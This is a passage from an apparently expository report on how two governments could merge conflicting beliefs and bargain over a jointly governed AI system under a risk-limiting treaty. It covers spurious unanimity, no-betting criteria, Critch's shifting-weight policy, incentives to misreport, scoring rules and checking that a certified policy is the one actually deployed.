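One response is to ask whether a group should always follow its members' unanimous wishes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he wants the duel only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6 (about 83%). Both want it because each is at least 85% sure he will win.

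They cannot both be right, since their chances of winning add up to 100%. Whatever the true chances are, the duel is worth −4 to them combined. If they held similar beliefs, they would call it off. Two governments are in much the same position if both prefer an AI race to a treaty because each expects to win.

Mongin (2016) called this *spurious unanimity*, in an article he wrote in 1997 that influenced the field long before a journal published it. The gentlemen disagree about both the facts and the value of the outcomes, and the two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not treat the gentlemen's agreement as a reason to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

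Spurious unanimity can arise only when parties differ in values as well as beliefs. Kyburg and Pittarelli point out that if parties share their values and all consider the same action best, it remains best under every weighted average of their beliefs. Governments that differed only about H could therefore merge their beliefs in a treaty without overturning an agreed choice. Kyburg and Pittarelli also warn that if the merger gives some party no weight, an action that ties for best among the other parties may win even though the ignored party prefers the action it tied with.

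### Respecting only some agreements

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that the group follow a unanimous preference only when the parties agree on the probability of every outcome involved. Their condition covers a lottery that uses a public source of random numbers, but not the choice between W and no deployment, because A and B disagree about how likely an accident is. They proved that this limited condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The argument for the probabilities has three steps:

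1. Take an event that every party considers exactly 50% likely, and two prizes of unequal value to the group. Each party is indifferent about which prize goes with the event happening and which with it not happening. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event 50%.
2. Suppose every party gives events E and F the same probability as each other, but the group considers F more likely. If the parties can divide events finely enough, some third event has a probability halfway between those of E and "not F", for every party and for the group. Every party gives this event 50%, but the group gives it less, which contradicts step 1.
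3. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the parties' probabilities for it. The same method of taking halfway events shows that the dependence is linear.

This leads back to the linear opinion pool. The theorem does not set the weights, and without further conditions some could even be negative.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) reports an objection that Mongin and Marcus Pivato call *complementary ignorance*. Parties may agree on a probability only because they have different private information. Suppose a fault has four equally likely explanations, numbered 1 to 4. Government A's secret tests leave only 1 and 2, while government B's leave only 1 and 3. Both give a 50% probability to "the explanation is 1 or 4", so the group must do the same. If they shared their test results, they would know that the explanation is 1, which makes the event certain.

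The opposite restriction is to follow unanimous preferences only when the parties value the relevant outcomes alike, even if their beliefs differ. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon applied this *common-taste* condition to credal sets. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), they showed that the group must then add up the parties' values in a utilitarian way and choose a credal set within the hull of the parties' sets.

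For A and B, this condition allows any range between 0.05 and 0.50. The hull merge qualifies, but so do the equal-weight average and A's own range, so the condition does not protect B from a merger that ignores its estimate. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) studies parties that each hold a single distribution. It derives a joint set that contains only weighted averages of their distributions, and also considers groups whose joint set must include every member's belief. If that set must also be convex, only the hull qualifies. The governments could therefore defend the hull merge as the one method that discards nobody's opinion and adds no doubt beyond their disagreement.

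### A ticket that both governments want

Such restrictions are a blunt way to deal with bets. A more direct approach is to test whether each deal depends on the parties' disagreement.

Suppose A sells B a ticket for 0.225 that pays 1 if H is real, with both amounts in the same units as the value of the deployments. By A's highest estimate, the ticket will pay out 0.15 on average, so A expects to gain at least 0.075. By B's lowest estimate, it will pay out 0.30 on average, so B also expects to gain at least 0.075. But if both used the same value of p, one's expected gain would equal the other's expected loss.

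The criterion in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) would not count this sale as an improvement. It requires every party involved to prefer the change by its own beliefs, and it also requires at least one belief, not necessarily held by anyone, under which they would all prefer the change.

The criterion allows some deals between people who disagree. In one of the paper's examples, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor gives it 30%. Success would bring in $10 million and failure would lose the $1 million investment. The investor pays for the project in return for half the profit. Both would accept this deal at either estimate, because it moves risk to someone who is willing to bear it.

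A regulator doesn't need to know the parties' beliefs to apply the criterion. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when every way of weighting the parties' gains gives a positive sum in at least one state of the world. Selling the ticket fails because, with equal weights, the sum is zero whether or not H is real. Moving from no deployment to W passes because both governments gain 46 if H is not real. The shared belief could serve as a certificate, since anyone who knows the payoffs can check that every party's expected gain is positive under it.

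Allowing any shared belief also creates a loophole. Suppose the modellers add a far-fetched state in which selling the ticket makes both governments rich. Both governments give that state a probability of zero, but a shared belief that gives it a high probability makes the sale attractive to both, so the ticket passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the states need to be chosen with care. They still prefer not to limit the test to mixtures of the parties' beliefs, because when the parties disagree at least one must be wrong, and all of them may be.

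Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, do use those mixtures. They start from a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson over whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe put the probability at 0.9 and Bob put it at 0.1. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open. Each expected to make 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

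Their *belief-neutral* test counts one option as worse than another if its total value is lower under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, so the judge doesn't have to decide who is right. Brunnermeier and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require adding up the parties' utilities. However, the test sometimes gives no answer. Suppose Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous and that destroying it would be worth $100 to the public. The bet's total value is then positive under Bob's belief and negative under Joe's, so the test can't rank it.

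The same thing happens with the governments' main dispute. If both used the same p, W would be worth 46 − 78p to each of them and L would be worth 18 − 8p, so W is better than no deployment if p is below 0.59, and better than L if p is below 0.40. The table applies the tests to four changes. Its last column shows a stricter test that Gayer suggested, under which every party must gain according to every party's beliefs.

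| Change | Do both governments want it? | Would both gain at some shared p? | Is the total gain positive at every p from 0.05 to 0.50? | Would both gain at every p from 0.05 to 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the ticket | Yes | No | No, it is always zero | No |
| From no deployment to W | Yes | Yes, below 0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| From L to W | No, only A does | Yes, below 0.40 | No, it turns negative above 0.40 | No |
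| From no deployment to W plus 78 tickets | Yes | Yes, below 0.41 | Yes | No |

Both governments' preference for W over no deployment is therefore not spurious, even though they disagree about p. W may still not be safe enough for the treaty, because these tests compare overall value and don't enforce a safety limit.

### How a deal can hide a bet

The last row of the table is a treaty in which the governments deploy W and A also sells B 78 tickets. The tickets insure B against H under W. Their income exactly offsets B's loss from H, so B gets 28.45 whatever p is. A gets at least 40.15 by its own estimate. Both do better than under the uncapped Nash lottery, which gave A 25.9 and B 10.4, and B now prefers W to L.

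The package as a whole passes the no-betting criterion because W is valuable enough to both governments to outweigh any loss from the tickets at some shared values of p. The tickets fail if the governments assess them as a separate change to a treaty that already includes W. Gayer's test rejects the whole package because A would lose 14.45 if p were 0.50. Someone drafting the treaty could therefore get a bet past the no-betting criterion by attaching it to something useful. A reviewer would have to assess each clause separately, and even that could miss a bet spread across several clauses.

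Insurance is a sensible reason to trade, but like the side payments in the bargaining example, it gives B less reason to object to W without making W any safer. People injured in an accident might not share in the compensation.

### Why overlapping ranges prevent bets

A could sell its ticket at any price between 0.15 and 0.30, the gap between the two governments' ranges. Antoine Billot and co-authors showed that parties with overlapping credal sets can't both gain from such a bet if they judge by the worst case and their starting positions don't depend on the event they would bet on.

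If some value of p lies in both sets, the parties' expected gains from a bet add up to zero at that value. Each party's worst-case gain can't be higher than its gain there, so the two worst-case gains can't both be positive. For example, if A widened its range to 0.05–0.35, it would want at least 0.35 for a ticket, and B would pay at most 0.30.

A and B are willing to bet because their ranges don't overlap, which is also why merging by intersection was useless for them. A government can avoid these bets by admitting more doubt about its estimate, which widens its range. But a party that judges policies by their worst case rejects more of them when its range is wide, and a government that is sure of its evidence has no reason to claim doubt it doesn't have.

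### A policy that settles bets

Economists have mostly looked for reasons to exclude such bets. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a jointly owned AI system must settle them for its policy to be Pareto optimal by the parties' own beliefs. Critch had in mind two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system. If sharing is unattractive, they may build rival systems under time pressure, so any gain a treaty misses makes a race more likely.

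In his model, each party has its own world model and utility function, and the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They choose a policy before the system starts to observe anything. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal only if, for some starting weights w, it chooses each action to maximise

w_A · P_A(observations) · E_A[U_A] + w_B · P_B(observations) · E_B[U_B].

Here P_A(observations) is the probability A's model assigned to the system's observations so far, given the system's actions. E_A[U_A] is A's expected utility under A's updated beliefs. The terms for B are defined in the same way. The system therefore evaluates each party's gains using that party's beliefs, and it shifts priority towards the party whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

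The proof treats the two parties as one imaginary party with a single uncertainty:

1. As in Nash's theory, lotteries make the set of expected utilities that the parties can reach convex. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of A's expected utility by A's beliefs and B's by B's.
2. Imagine that a coin with probabilities w_A and w_B decides how the world works. If it lands on A's side, A's model is true and the system should serve A's goals. Otherwise B's model is true and the system should serve B's goals. The weighted sum is the expected utility in this imaginary world.
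3. The best policy for this world learns about the coin from its observations. If B's model predicted them better, B's side becomes more likely and B's goals get more weight.

Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction. Better predictions don't show that B's goals are more worthy, but the parties would miss out on possible gains unless the system acted as though the predictions did show this. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

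Critch illustrates the difference with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice thinks the robot's camera has a 90% chance of seeing the cake as red rather than green, and Bob thinks it has a 90% chance of seeing green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot that puts fixed weights on their updated expected utilities can't do this. It always splits the cake if the weights are nearly equal, and always favours the same person if they are far apart.

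This policy is the kind of bet that the economists' tests reject. Alice and Bob each expect to do better with it than by splitting the cake, but their combined payoff is certain to be lower. Under any shared belief about the colour, the policy is worth 30 in total, while splitting the cake is worth 40.

### Shifting weights between A and B

Suppose the AI system can run a test for H that raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if H is real and 0.2 if it is not. A's midpoint estimate for H is 0.10 and B's is 0.40, so A gives an alarm a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and B gives it 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the weights start out equal and the alarm sounds, they shift to a ratio of 0.44 to 0.26, or about 63% for B and 37% for A. If there is no alarm, they become about 57% for A and 43% for B.

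This can change the system's choice. An alarm is as strong a sign of H as the test result in the pooling example, so A's estimate of p again rises to 0.308 and B's to 0.727. A still prefers W to L, by 6.5, but B prefers L by 22.9. If A starts with 80% of the weight, the system chooses W when the weights are fixed, but under Critch's formula A's weight falls to 70% and the system chooses L.

The shift from a single disagreement is limited. If further tests eventually proved that H was real, B's weight would rise to 80% from an equal start, because B had considered H four times as likely as A did. But a system that runs for years will settle many disagreements. If ten independent disputes like this one were all resolved in B's favor, B's weight would be about a million times A's. A party that gave zero probability to something that then happened would lose all its weight at once.

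Critch's formula is harder to apply to credal sets because it assumes each party has a single distribution. The probability of an alarm ranges from 0.23 to 0.29 across A's credal set and from 0.38 to 0.50 across B's. An alarm could therefore multiply B's weight relative to A's by anything from 1.3 to 2.2, and the governments would have to agree in advance which figure to use.

They would also have to agree on the starting weights. Ignoring one party completely is Pareto optimal in Critch's sense, and he notes that the theorem leaves out what each party could get without a deal. A bargaining rule such as the Nash solution could set the weights, but the parties would be bargaining over policies that include bets.

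### Would the loser stay in the treaty?

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate the theorem and discuss what it means for contracts and treaties. They suggest that making the bets explicit could produce more attractive deals, provided the parties remain "willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled". Critch and Russell acknowledge that their model is unrealistic in assuming that the parties choose the policy once and have no control over the system afterwards.

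A government that loses a bet might still have good reason to stay in the treaty. After one alarm, A has less influence and the system chooses L. But A now gives H a probability of 0.308, and by that estimate L is worth 15.5 to it, so A does better to stay if its alternative is worth less than that. A would also find it hard to claim that the system cheated, because both governments approved the test and the formula beforehand. It could more plausibly dispute whether the alarm was genuine, so the treaty would need to specify who checks the test.

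The package with 78 tickets is much less stable. If the governments proved that H was real, both would want to switch from W, now worth −32 to each of them, to L, now worth 10. A would also owe B 78, but it could avoid the debt by leaving the treaty and losing only the 10 that L is worth. If nothing else deterred A from leaving, it would honor at most ten tickets.

B can foresee this before it signs. At its lowest estimate of p, a ticket that costs 0.225 is worth buying only if B thinks A is at least 75% likely to pay. A could solve the problem by depositing the money with a third party before the governments know whether H is real. For a hazard with national consequences, the deposit would have to be very large, and A would have to trust whoever held it.

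The system can shift its priorities between the governments itself, so the loser has no payment to make. That makes the promise more believable, but only while the loser can't take back control. If the system runs in A's data centres, A could switch it off when A's weight fell too low. The governments could make this less tempting by guaranteeing each party a minimum weight, say 30%, however badly its model predicted. The minimum would rule out some bets that both governments would have been glad to make at the start, but it would also keep a government whose model turned out to be wrong from losing its say over what counts as harm.

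## Misstating beliefs and goals for advantage

A guaranteed minimum weight would protect a government that had lied about its model as well as one whose model turned out to be wrong. So far, A and B have reported their beliefs, values and fallbacks honestly, but the merging and bargaining methods take these reports as inputs and can't test them. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premise that p, the probability that hazard H is real, is at most 0.50, but not that anyone believes the premise.

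### What a false report is worth

B's real range for p is 0.30 to 0.50, but suppose it reports a maximum of 0.70. Under the treaty's 1% limit, a lottery can then give the wide deployment W at most a 25% chance, down from 40%. W also appears to be worth −8.6 to B, and the limited deployment L appears to be worth 12.4. If q is the chance of W, the Nash product becomes (16.8 + 17.5q)(12.4 − 21q). This falls as q rises, so the uncapped Nash solution moves from a 0.52 chance of W to L for certain. By B's real beliefs, L is worth 14, compared with 10.36 for the lottery it would get by reporting honestly.

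| Highest p that B states | Most chance of W under the 1% limit | Chance of W, uncapped Nash solution | Real worth to B | Real worth to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 10.36 | 25.9 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 12.83 | 19.7 |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0 | 14 | 16.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 | 14 | 16.8 |

B gets about two thirds of the possible gain from the small lie of stating 0.55, and A could hardly prove that B's experts really meant 0.50.

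A has little to gain by understating p while the 1% limit applies, because B's estimate sets the cap on W. Without the limit, A could raise the chance of W to 0.68 by claiming to be certain that H is not real. A could gain more by lying about its values. If it claimed that L was no better for it than having no deal, the uncapped Nash solution would choose W for certain. A could also invent a fallback, such as the weaker system that raised the chance of W to 0.81 in the bargaining example. This would have the same effect as a real one if B believed it existed.

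If both governments lie, they can lose the deal. Suppose B states 0.70, which caps the chance of W at 25%, and A claims a fallback worth 22, which makes A appear to need at least a 30% chance of W. The solver would find no possible agreement, and both governments would get 0. If both had been honest, the capped lottery would have given them 23.8 and 11.2.

Asking for less information doesn't prevent this. Choo and colleagues use yes-or-no questions to find an acceptable lottery, but B could refuse every lottery that gave W more than a 10% chance, and the search would treat 10% as B's real boundary.

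### A veto for every party

Under the hull merge, the most pessimistic report sets the safety bound, so a party can raise the bound by lying but can't lower it below the level implied by the other party's report. If A understates p, nothing changes, because the worst case comes from B. The certificate therefore remains sound as long as at least one government honestly reports a set that contains the true probabilities. Averaging lacks this protection. Under the equal-weight linear pool of the midpoints, A could state 0.05 instead of 0.10, which would lower the pooled p to 0.225 and make W legal at 0.98%. The geometric pool is even more vulnerable to understatement, because if one party gives H a probability of zero, the pooled probability is zero unless the other party is certain that H is real.

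This protection also gives every party a veto. A government that really put p at no more than 0.20 would put the bound for W at 0.88% and consider it compliant. If it wanted to block W for commercial reasons, it could state 0.24, which would raise the bound to 1.04% and make W fail. No claim about H can block L, but a party could claim to have found another hazard. If A said there was a 1% chance of a fault that would always cause an accident under L, A's upper probability for L would be about 1.16%, and L would fail too.

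The other governments can't distinguish such a claim from an honest warning, and a treaty that ignored warnings from a single government would defeat the main purpose of using the hull. Capping each party's weight, as in the ten-government example, takes the veto away from honest outliers as well as liars.

### What bargaining theory says about lying

Economists study this problem by treating the reports as moves in a game. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff t between 0 and 1 that the country will charge on EU goods. The EU's utility is 1 − t, and the country's is √t. The square root makes the country *risk-averse*, meaning that it prefers a certain tariff to a gamble with the same average. The Nash solution is a tariff of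 1/3. If the country claims that its utility is t, the solution becomes 1/2. A risk-averse party gives up more to avoid a failed negotiation, so it gains by hiding its risk aversion.

According to Kıbrıs, *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) gives a general version of this result. If everyone knows which outcomes each party prefers but not how much risk it would take to get them, each party does best under the Nash solution by reporting the least risk-averse preferences available, whatever the other side reports. When two parties divide a single good, both do this and end up with equal shares.

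*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers two parties who divide several goods and can misstate their whole utility functions. For a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, one possible equilibrium is the division the parties would reach by trading at market prices with equal budgets. The choice between those two rules may therefore matter less than a comparison based on honest reports would suggest.

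A jointly governed AI system is closer to a public good, since both governments get the same deployment. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends Sobel's result to public goods, but only under further assumptions about the parties' preferences, even when there are just two parties. Kıbrıs also warns that the outcome may not be Pareto optimal after both sides distort their reports.

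Under the Nash solution, a party that lies to an honest opponent can at most double its gain. In the rescaled units of Nash's proof, the solution under honest reports gives each party a gain of 1, and no feasible pair of gains adds up to more than 2. The honest opponent never ends up below its fallback, so its gain is at least 0 and the liar's is at most 2. B's lie raises its gain by 35%.

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, prove that the same limit of 2 holds for any number of voters dividing a budget among projects. A lottery over policies has the same mathematical form, with probability in place of money. In almost all of their simulated votes, some voter could gain by lying under the Nash rule, but never by much. Under the egalitarian rule, the largest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of projects. A could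 play down the value of what it receives, a tactic described in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016). If A claimed that L was worth only 5 to it, the egalitarian rule would give W a 25% chance instead of none.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no party can gain by misreporting. Aziz and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and co-authors that no strategy-proof rule for dividing a budget can be Pareto optimal and also guarantee every voter a positive share. They add that under any rule that gives groups the same fair share as the Nash rule, the largest gain from lying is at least a factor of 2. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives a case where a party can gain by lying under the Nash solution even when parties can only approve or reject each option.

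### Deals that private information prevents

Side payments raise the same problem. W is worth 17.5 more than L to A and 7 less to B, so A could pay B to accept W. Any payment between 7 and 17.5 would benefit both, but A has a reason to understate its gain and B has a reason to overstate its loss.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, analysed a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. They proved that if the ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

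- each side does best by reporting honestly when it expects the other to do so;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more;
- no outsider pays a subsidy.

The theorem also applies to more elaborate negotiating procedures. Any equilibrium of any procedure has an equivalent in which both sides report their values to a mediator, who carries out their original strategies for them. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this mediated procedure, so the theorem applies to it and therefore to the original.

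In the main example, both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best procedure makes the sale only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. It loses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the smallest ones and account for only 16% of the total gain. In this procedure, each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the object at 0.4 then asks for 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers 0.48, so there is no sale. The smallest subsidy that would save every worthwhile deal is 1/6, equal to the whole expected gain from trade.

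The theorem has exceptions. It assumes that values can fall anywhere in their ranges, and Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with two possible values per side in which a fixed price always leads to efficient trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that a person's wealth doesn't affect how much money an object is worth to them. It shows that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect the parties' utilities too strongly.

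### Median rules

When the parties are choosing a single number, taking the median of their reports can remove the reason to lie. This requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each party has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed why the median is central among the strategy-proof rules for such choices. A party whose favourite is above the median changes nothing by exaggerating upwards, and if it reports a value below the median, it can only pull the result further from what it wants. This is why a median with a fixed reference value protected the risk limit from exaggeration, and it is part of why Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for thresholds.

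The governments could choose q in the same way, but B prefers 0 and A prefers the highest value the treaty allows, so the median would always be the reference value. Neither government could gain by lying, because their reports would hardly affect the result, but they would have to bargain over the reference value instead.

Medians are also hard to extend to whole probability distributions. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) proves that one strategy-proof way of combining experts' probabilities must follow a single expert if it also has to preserve certainty.

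A mediator could instead ask each party only which direction it would like to move from a proposed agreement. Exaggerating wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the direction. But *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) shows that a mediator with only this information can't find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in general. For lotteries between W and L, A would always ask for a higher chance of W and B for a lower one, so the mediator would have no basis for choosing a lottery.

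### Paying for accurate forecasts

A *scoring rule* rewards or penalises a forecaster based on its forecast and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if the forecaster expects no other report to score better than its real belief, and *strictly proper* if it expects every other report to score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Suppose B believes that p is 0.50, and a treaty fines it S times its Brier score. Stating 0.70 increases the expected fine by 0.04S. The lie is worth 3.64 to B under the uncapped Nash solution, so S above 91 would deter it. At S = 91, though, B could state 0.60 and still get L for certain, while increasing its expected fine by only 0.91. Even stating 0.51 would lower the chance of W from 0.52 to 0.42. That is worth 0.67 to B, and the expected fine rises by less than 0.01. For small lies, the benefit is proportional to the size of the lie and the increase in the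 expected fine is proportional to its square, so B gains from some exaggeration whatever the value of S.

Ordinary scoring rules assume that forecasters don't care how their forecasts are used. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops rules for experts who do care and would misstate their forecasts to influence the decision. To offset B's interest in the decision, the treaty's designers would need to know how much B gains from L, which is another figure that only B can report.

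Scoring also requires an outcome that people will soon observe. People may never learn whether H is real, so the treaty might have to score forecasts of an accident instead. B's lie makes this harder because it leads to L, under which accidents are rare whether or not H is real. The lie raises B's highest stated accident probability for L from 0.30% to 0.38%. For that difference to reduce B's payoff by 3.64, S would have to be about 5.7 million, although both governments value an accident at −2,000.

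Credal sets make truthful reports even harder to reward. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) consider a forecaster who prefers one report to another only if its expected score is at least as high under every distribution in the forecaster's set. They prove that no scoring rule is strictly proper for such a forecaster, and that any proper rule must give every report the same score. This is because the forecaster can't rank two reports when one scores better under some distributions and the other under the rest, which is true of many pairs.

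Their solution is for the decision maker to tell the forecaster how it will use the set, for example by taking an average or the worst case. The forecaster can then rank the reports, but full honesty still isn't strictly best. If B knows that only the worst case counts, stating exactly 0.50 leads to the same decision as stating 0.30 to 0.50. Singh and colleagues therefore randomize how the distributions are combined. The decision maker announces the probabilities of different weightings, collects the report, draws one weighting, and pays the forecaster a share of what the resulting decision earns. If every weighting is possible, only reporting the true set earns the forecaster the most on average.

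The draw would pick a point in B's stated range. If it picked the midpoint, B would want that to be 0.40, and if it picked the top, B would want that to be 0.50. Only the honest range, 0.30 to 0.50, satisfies both.

This proof's conditions would be hard to meet in a treaty. B must resolve its own uncertainty with the weighting that the draw selects, so the result doesn't cover a government that always plans for the worst case. The best decision must also be unique for every possible distribution, but in a choice between two deployments, the two tie at some value of p. The governments could use a finer choice, such as the size of a bet, but they would still have to observe its outcome, and B would still care more about W than about its payment.

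### Evidence, limits and compensation

Since payments work poorly for a single slow hazard, the governments could require published evidence for each credal set. To justify raising its highest p from 0.50 to 0.70, B would have to show evidence 2.33 times as likely if H is real as if it is not. This would rule out careless exaggeration, but a government could still publish selectively. Suppose H is not real and B secretly runs five independent tests, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm. There is a 67% chance that at least one raises an alarm, and B could publish only that one. To limit this, the treaty could require each government to register its tests in advance. Intelligence reports are harder to handle, because a government may have honest reasons to keep its best evidence secret.

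The treaty could limit the width of each range. A maximum of 0.20 would stop B from stretching its range from 0.30–0.50 to 0.30–0.70, but B could move the whole range to 0.50–0.70 instead. The limit would mainly affect a government that is honest but very uncertain, by forcing it to claim more precision than it has.

Penalties for beliefs that later prove wrong have the opposite weakness, because they can punish honest warnings. If B honestly gives H a probability of 0.50, it expects H not to be real half of the time. A single outcome can't refute any probability except 0 or 1. If B regularly stated 0.70 when it believed 0.50, it would take an average of about 34 independent, resolved disputes to provide evidence of 20 to 1 that its figures were too high. Critch's rule, which shifts priority towards the party that predicted better, penalises exaggeration gradually over many such disputes,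 but it only matters to a government that expects the system to run for a long time.

The governments could also require a party whose beliefs tightened the bound to compensate the others. If B had to pay A the 1.75 that A loses with each reduction of 0.1 in the chance of W, B would no longer profit from overstating p. But B wouldn't profit from honesty either, so it would do better to understate p until W complied with the bound. Understating p is probably the worse lie for a safety treaty. A payment of 0.7, B's gain from each reduction, would leave B with no reason to lie in either direction, but only B knows that figure. If A's loss determined the payment, A would also have a reason to overstate that loss.

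A price fixed in advance avoids this last problem because no report can change it. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proves that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. If the price of B's consent to W were 10, A would pay it and B would accept, because 10 lies between A's gain and B's loss. To choose such a price, the governments would have to estimate A's gain and B's loss before either side revealed anything.

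## What each signatory would need in order to accept the proof

Suppose A and B each report honestly what they believe and want. The solver picks a policy, the verifier produces a certificate, and both governments' checkers accept it. At this point, nobody has deployed or restrained anything. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that a proof's value depends on which parties will act on it. A government that acts on a joint proof exposes its own people to the consequences if the premises are wrong, so it would probably want at least five things before accepting the proof.

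| What a government needs | What mathematics can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| The proof covers its own beliefs | A merging rule that includes every reported distribution | Whether the premises that everyone shares are true |
| The limit on risk meets its own demand | A comparison of the proven bound with the limit | The limit |
| It can check the certificate, and the certificate concerns the system that runs | The check, and part of the link to the running system | Proof that no other system is running |
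| The deal beats its fallback, now and after new evidence | The value of each outcome, given the stated beliefs and values | Whether a rival will keep its promises |
| Its legislature and public can defend the deal | Very little | Almost all of it |

### Beliefs and limits

The hull merge covers each government's beliefs by construction, but a government can rely on any bound at least as high as its own highest estimate of the risk, even if the merged set leaves out its beliefs. Under equal-weight averaging, the merged range for p, the probability that hazard H is real, runs from 0.175 to 0.325 and contains none of A's range. The resulting bound for the limited deployment L is 0.23%. A can still rely on it, because A's highest estimate is 0.16%. B is more worried about the hazard and can't rely on it, because its highest estimate is 0.30%.

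Giving each party a certificate from its own model, tested against its own limit, would satisfy both needs without a merger. But it would not resolve doubts about the premises both governments share, such as the engineers' figures for how often each deployment leads to an accident. If A employs the engineers, B has to decide whether to trust them, and no rule for combining rival estimates can settle that.

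### The system that actually runs

A certificate describes a policy written in a formal language, and B also needs to know that A's data centre is running that policy. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and names three relevant fields that she says need further work at this scale. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Confidential computing uses chips that run a program in a sealed area and can sign a statement of which program they loaded. Supply-chain security tracks where components come from.

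Combined, they might work as follows:

1. A publishes a short digital fingerprint of the policy, computed so that nobody can feasibly find a different policy with the same one.
2. The certificate names the fingerprint, and B's checker confirms that the proof is about that policy.
3. The chips in A's data centre sign a statement with the fingerprint of the program they are running.
4. B compares the two fingerprints.

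B still has to trust whoever made the chips and holds their signing keys, which may be a company in A's territory. B also learns nothing about a second data centre A has not declared. Arms inspectors face the same problem and deal with it by visiting sites and gathering intelligence.

Government A could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the policy meets the limit in a world model that A keeps private. But this would give government B no reason to think the policy is safe, because B couldn't tell whether it agrees with the model's assumptions. The technique is suitable for hiding the details of a policy, as long as both governments can see the model.

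### A deal that survives new evidence

If neither government has a fallback, both would sign a treaty for L alone, which is worth 16.8 to A and 14 to B. Whether they stay in the treaty depends on what they learn later. For example, a government that loses a hidden bet may have reason to leave. But the governments can also use new evidence to design a better treaty.

Suppose they can run the test for H, which is right 80% of the time, before they deploy anything. The treaty prescribes L after an alarm and the wide deployment W otherwise. Each government updates its own range for p and judges by its worst case:

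| Test result | A's highest p | What A prefers | B's highest p | What B prefers | Highest accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.41 | L (14.7, against 13.7 for W) | 0.80 | L (11.6, against −16.4) | 0.42% |
| No alarm | 0.04 | W (42.7, against 17.7 for L) | 0.20 | W (30.4, against 16.4) | 0.88% |

The governments agree after either result, and both deployments meet the 1% limit when the treaty prescribes them. Before the test, the plan is worth 34.6 to A and 21.0 to B, compared with 23.8 and 11.2 for the best lottery the limit allows. A even does slightly better under the plan than it would with W for certain. The governments still disagree about p, but this no longer affects what they should do.

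They can verify this before signing by checking a short table that shows, for each listed result, whether every party does better inside the treaty than outside it. The table leaves out results that nobody thought to list, and the calculation depends on the test being as good as they believe. If B suspected that the test would miss a real hazard half the time, a test that found nothing would lower B's highest p only to 0.38, and W would fail at 1.6%. The dispute would then be about the test instead of the hazard, which might be easier to settle because engineers can try a test on faults they have planted.

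Fallbacks can also change for reasons unrelated to the treaty. If further tests proved that H was real, L would be worth 10 to each government, no more than the weaker system that A might have built for itself. Freely available AI could have a similar effect. Ammann's programme reported in an update that the pace of AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. If anyone can download a dangerous system, a treaty between two governments controls less of the danger, and each gets less in return for its restraint.

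### Votes, parliaments and the public

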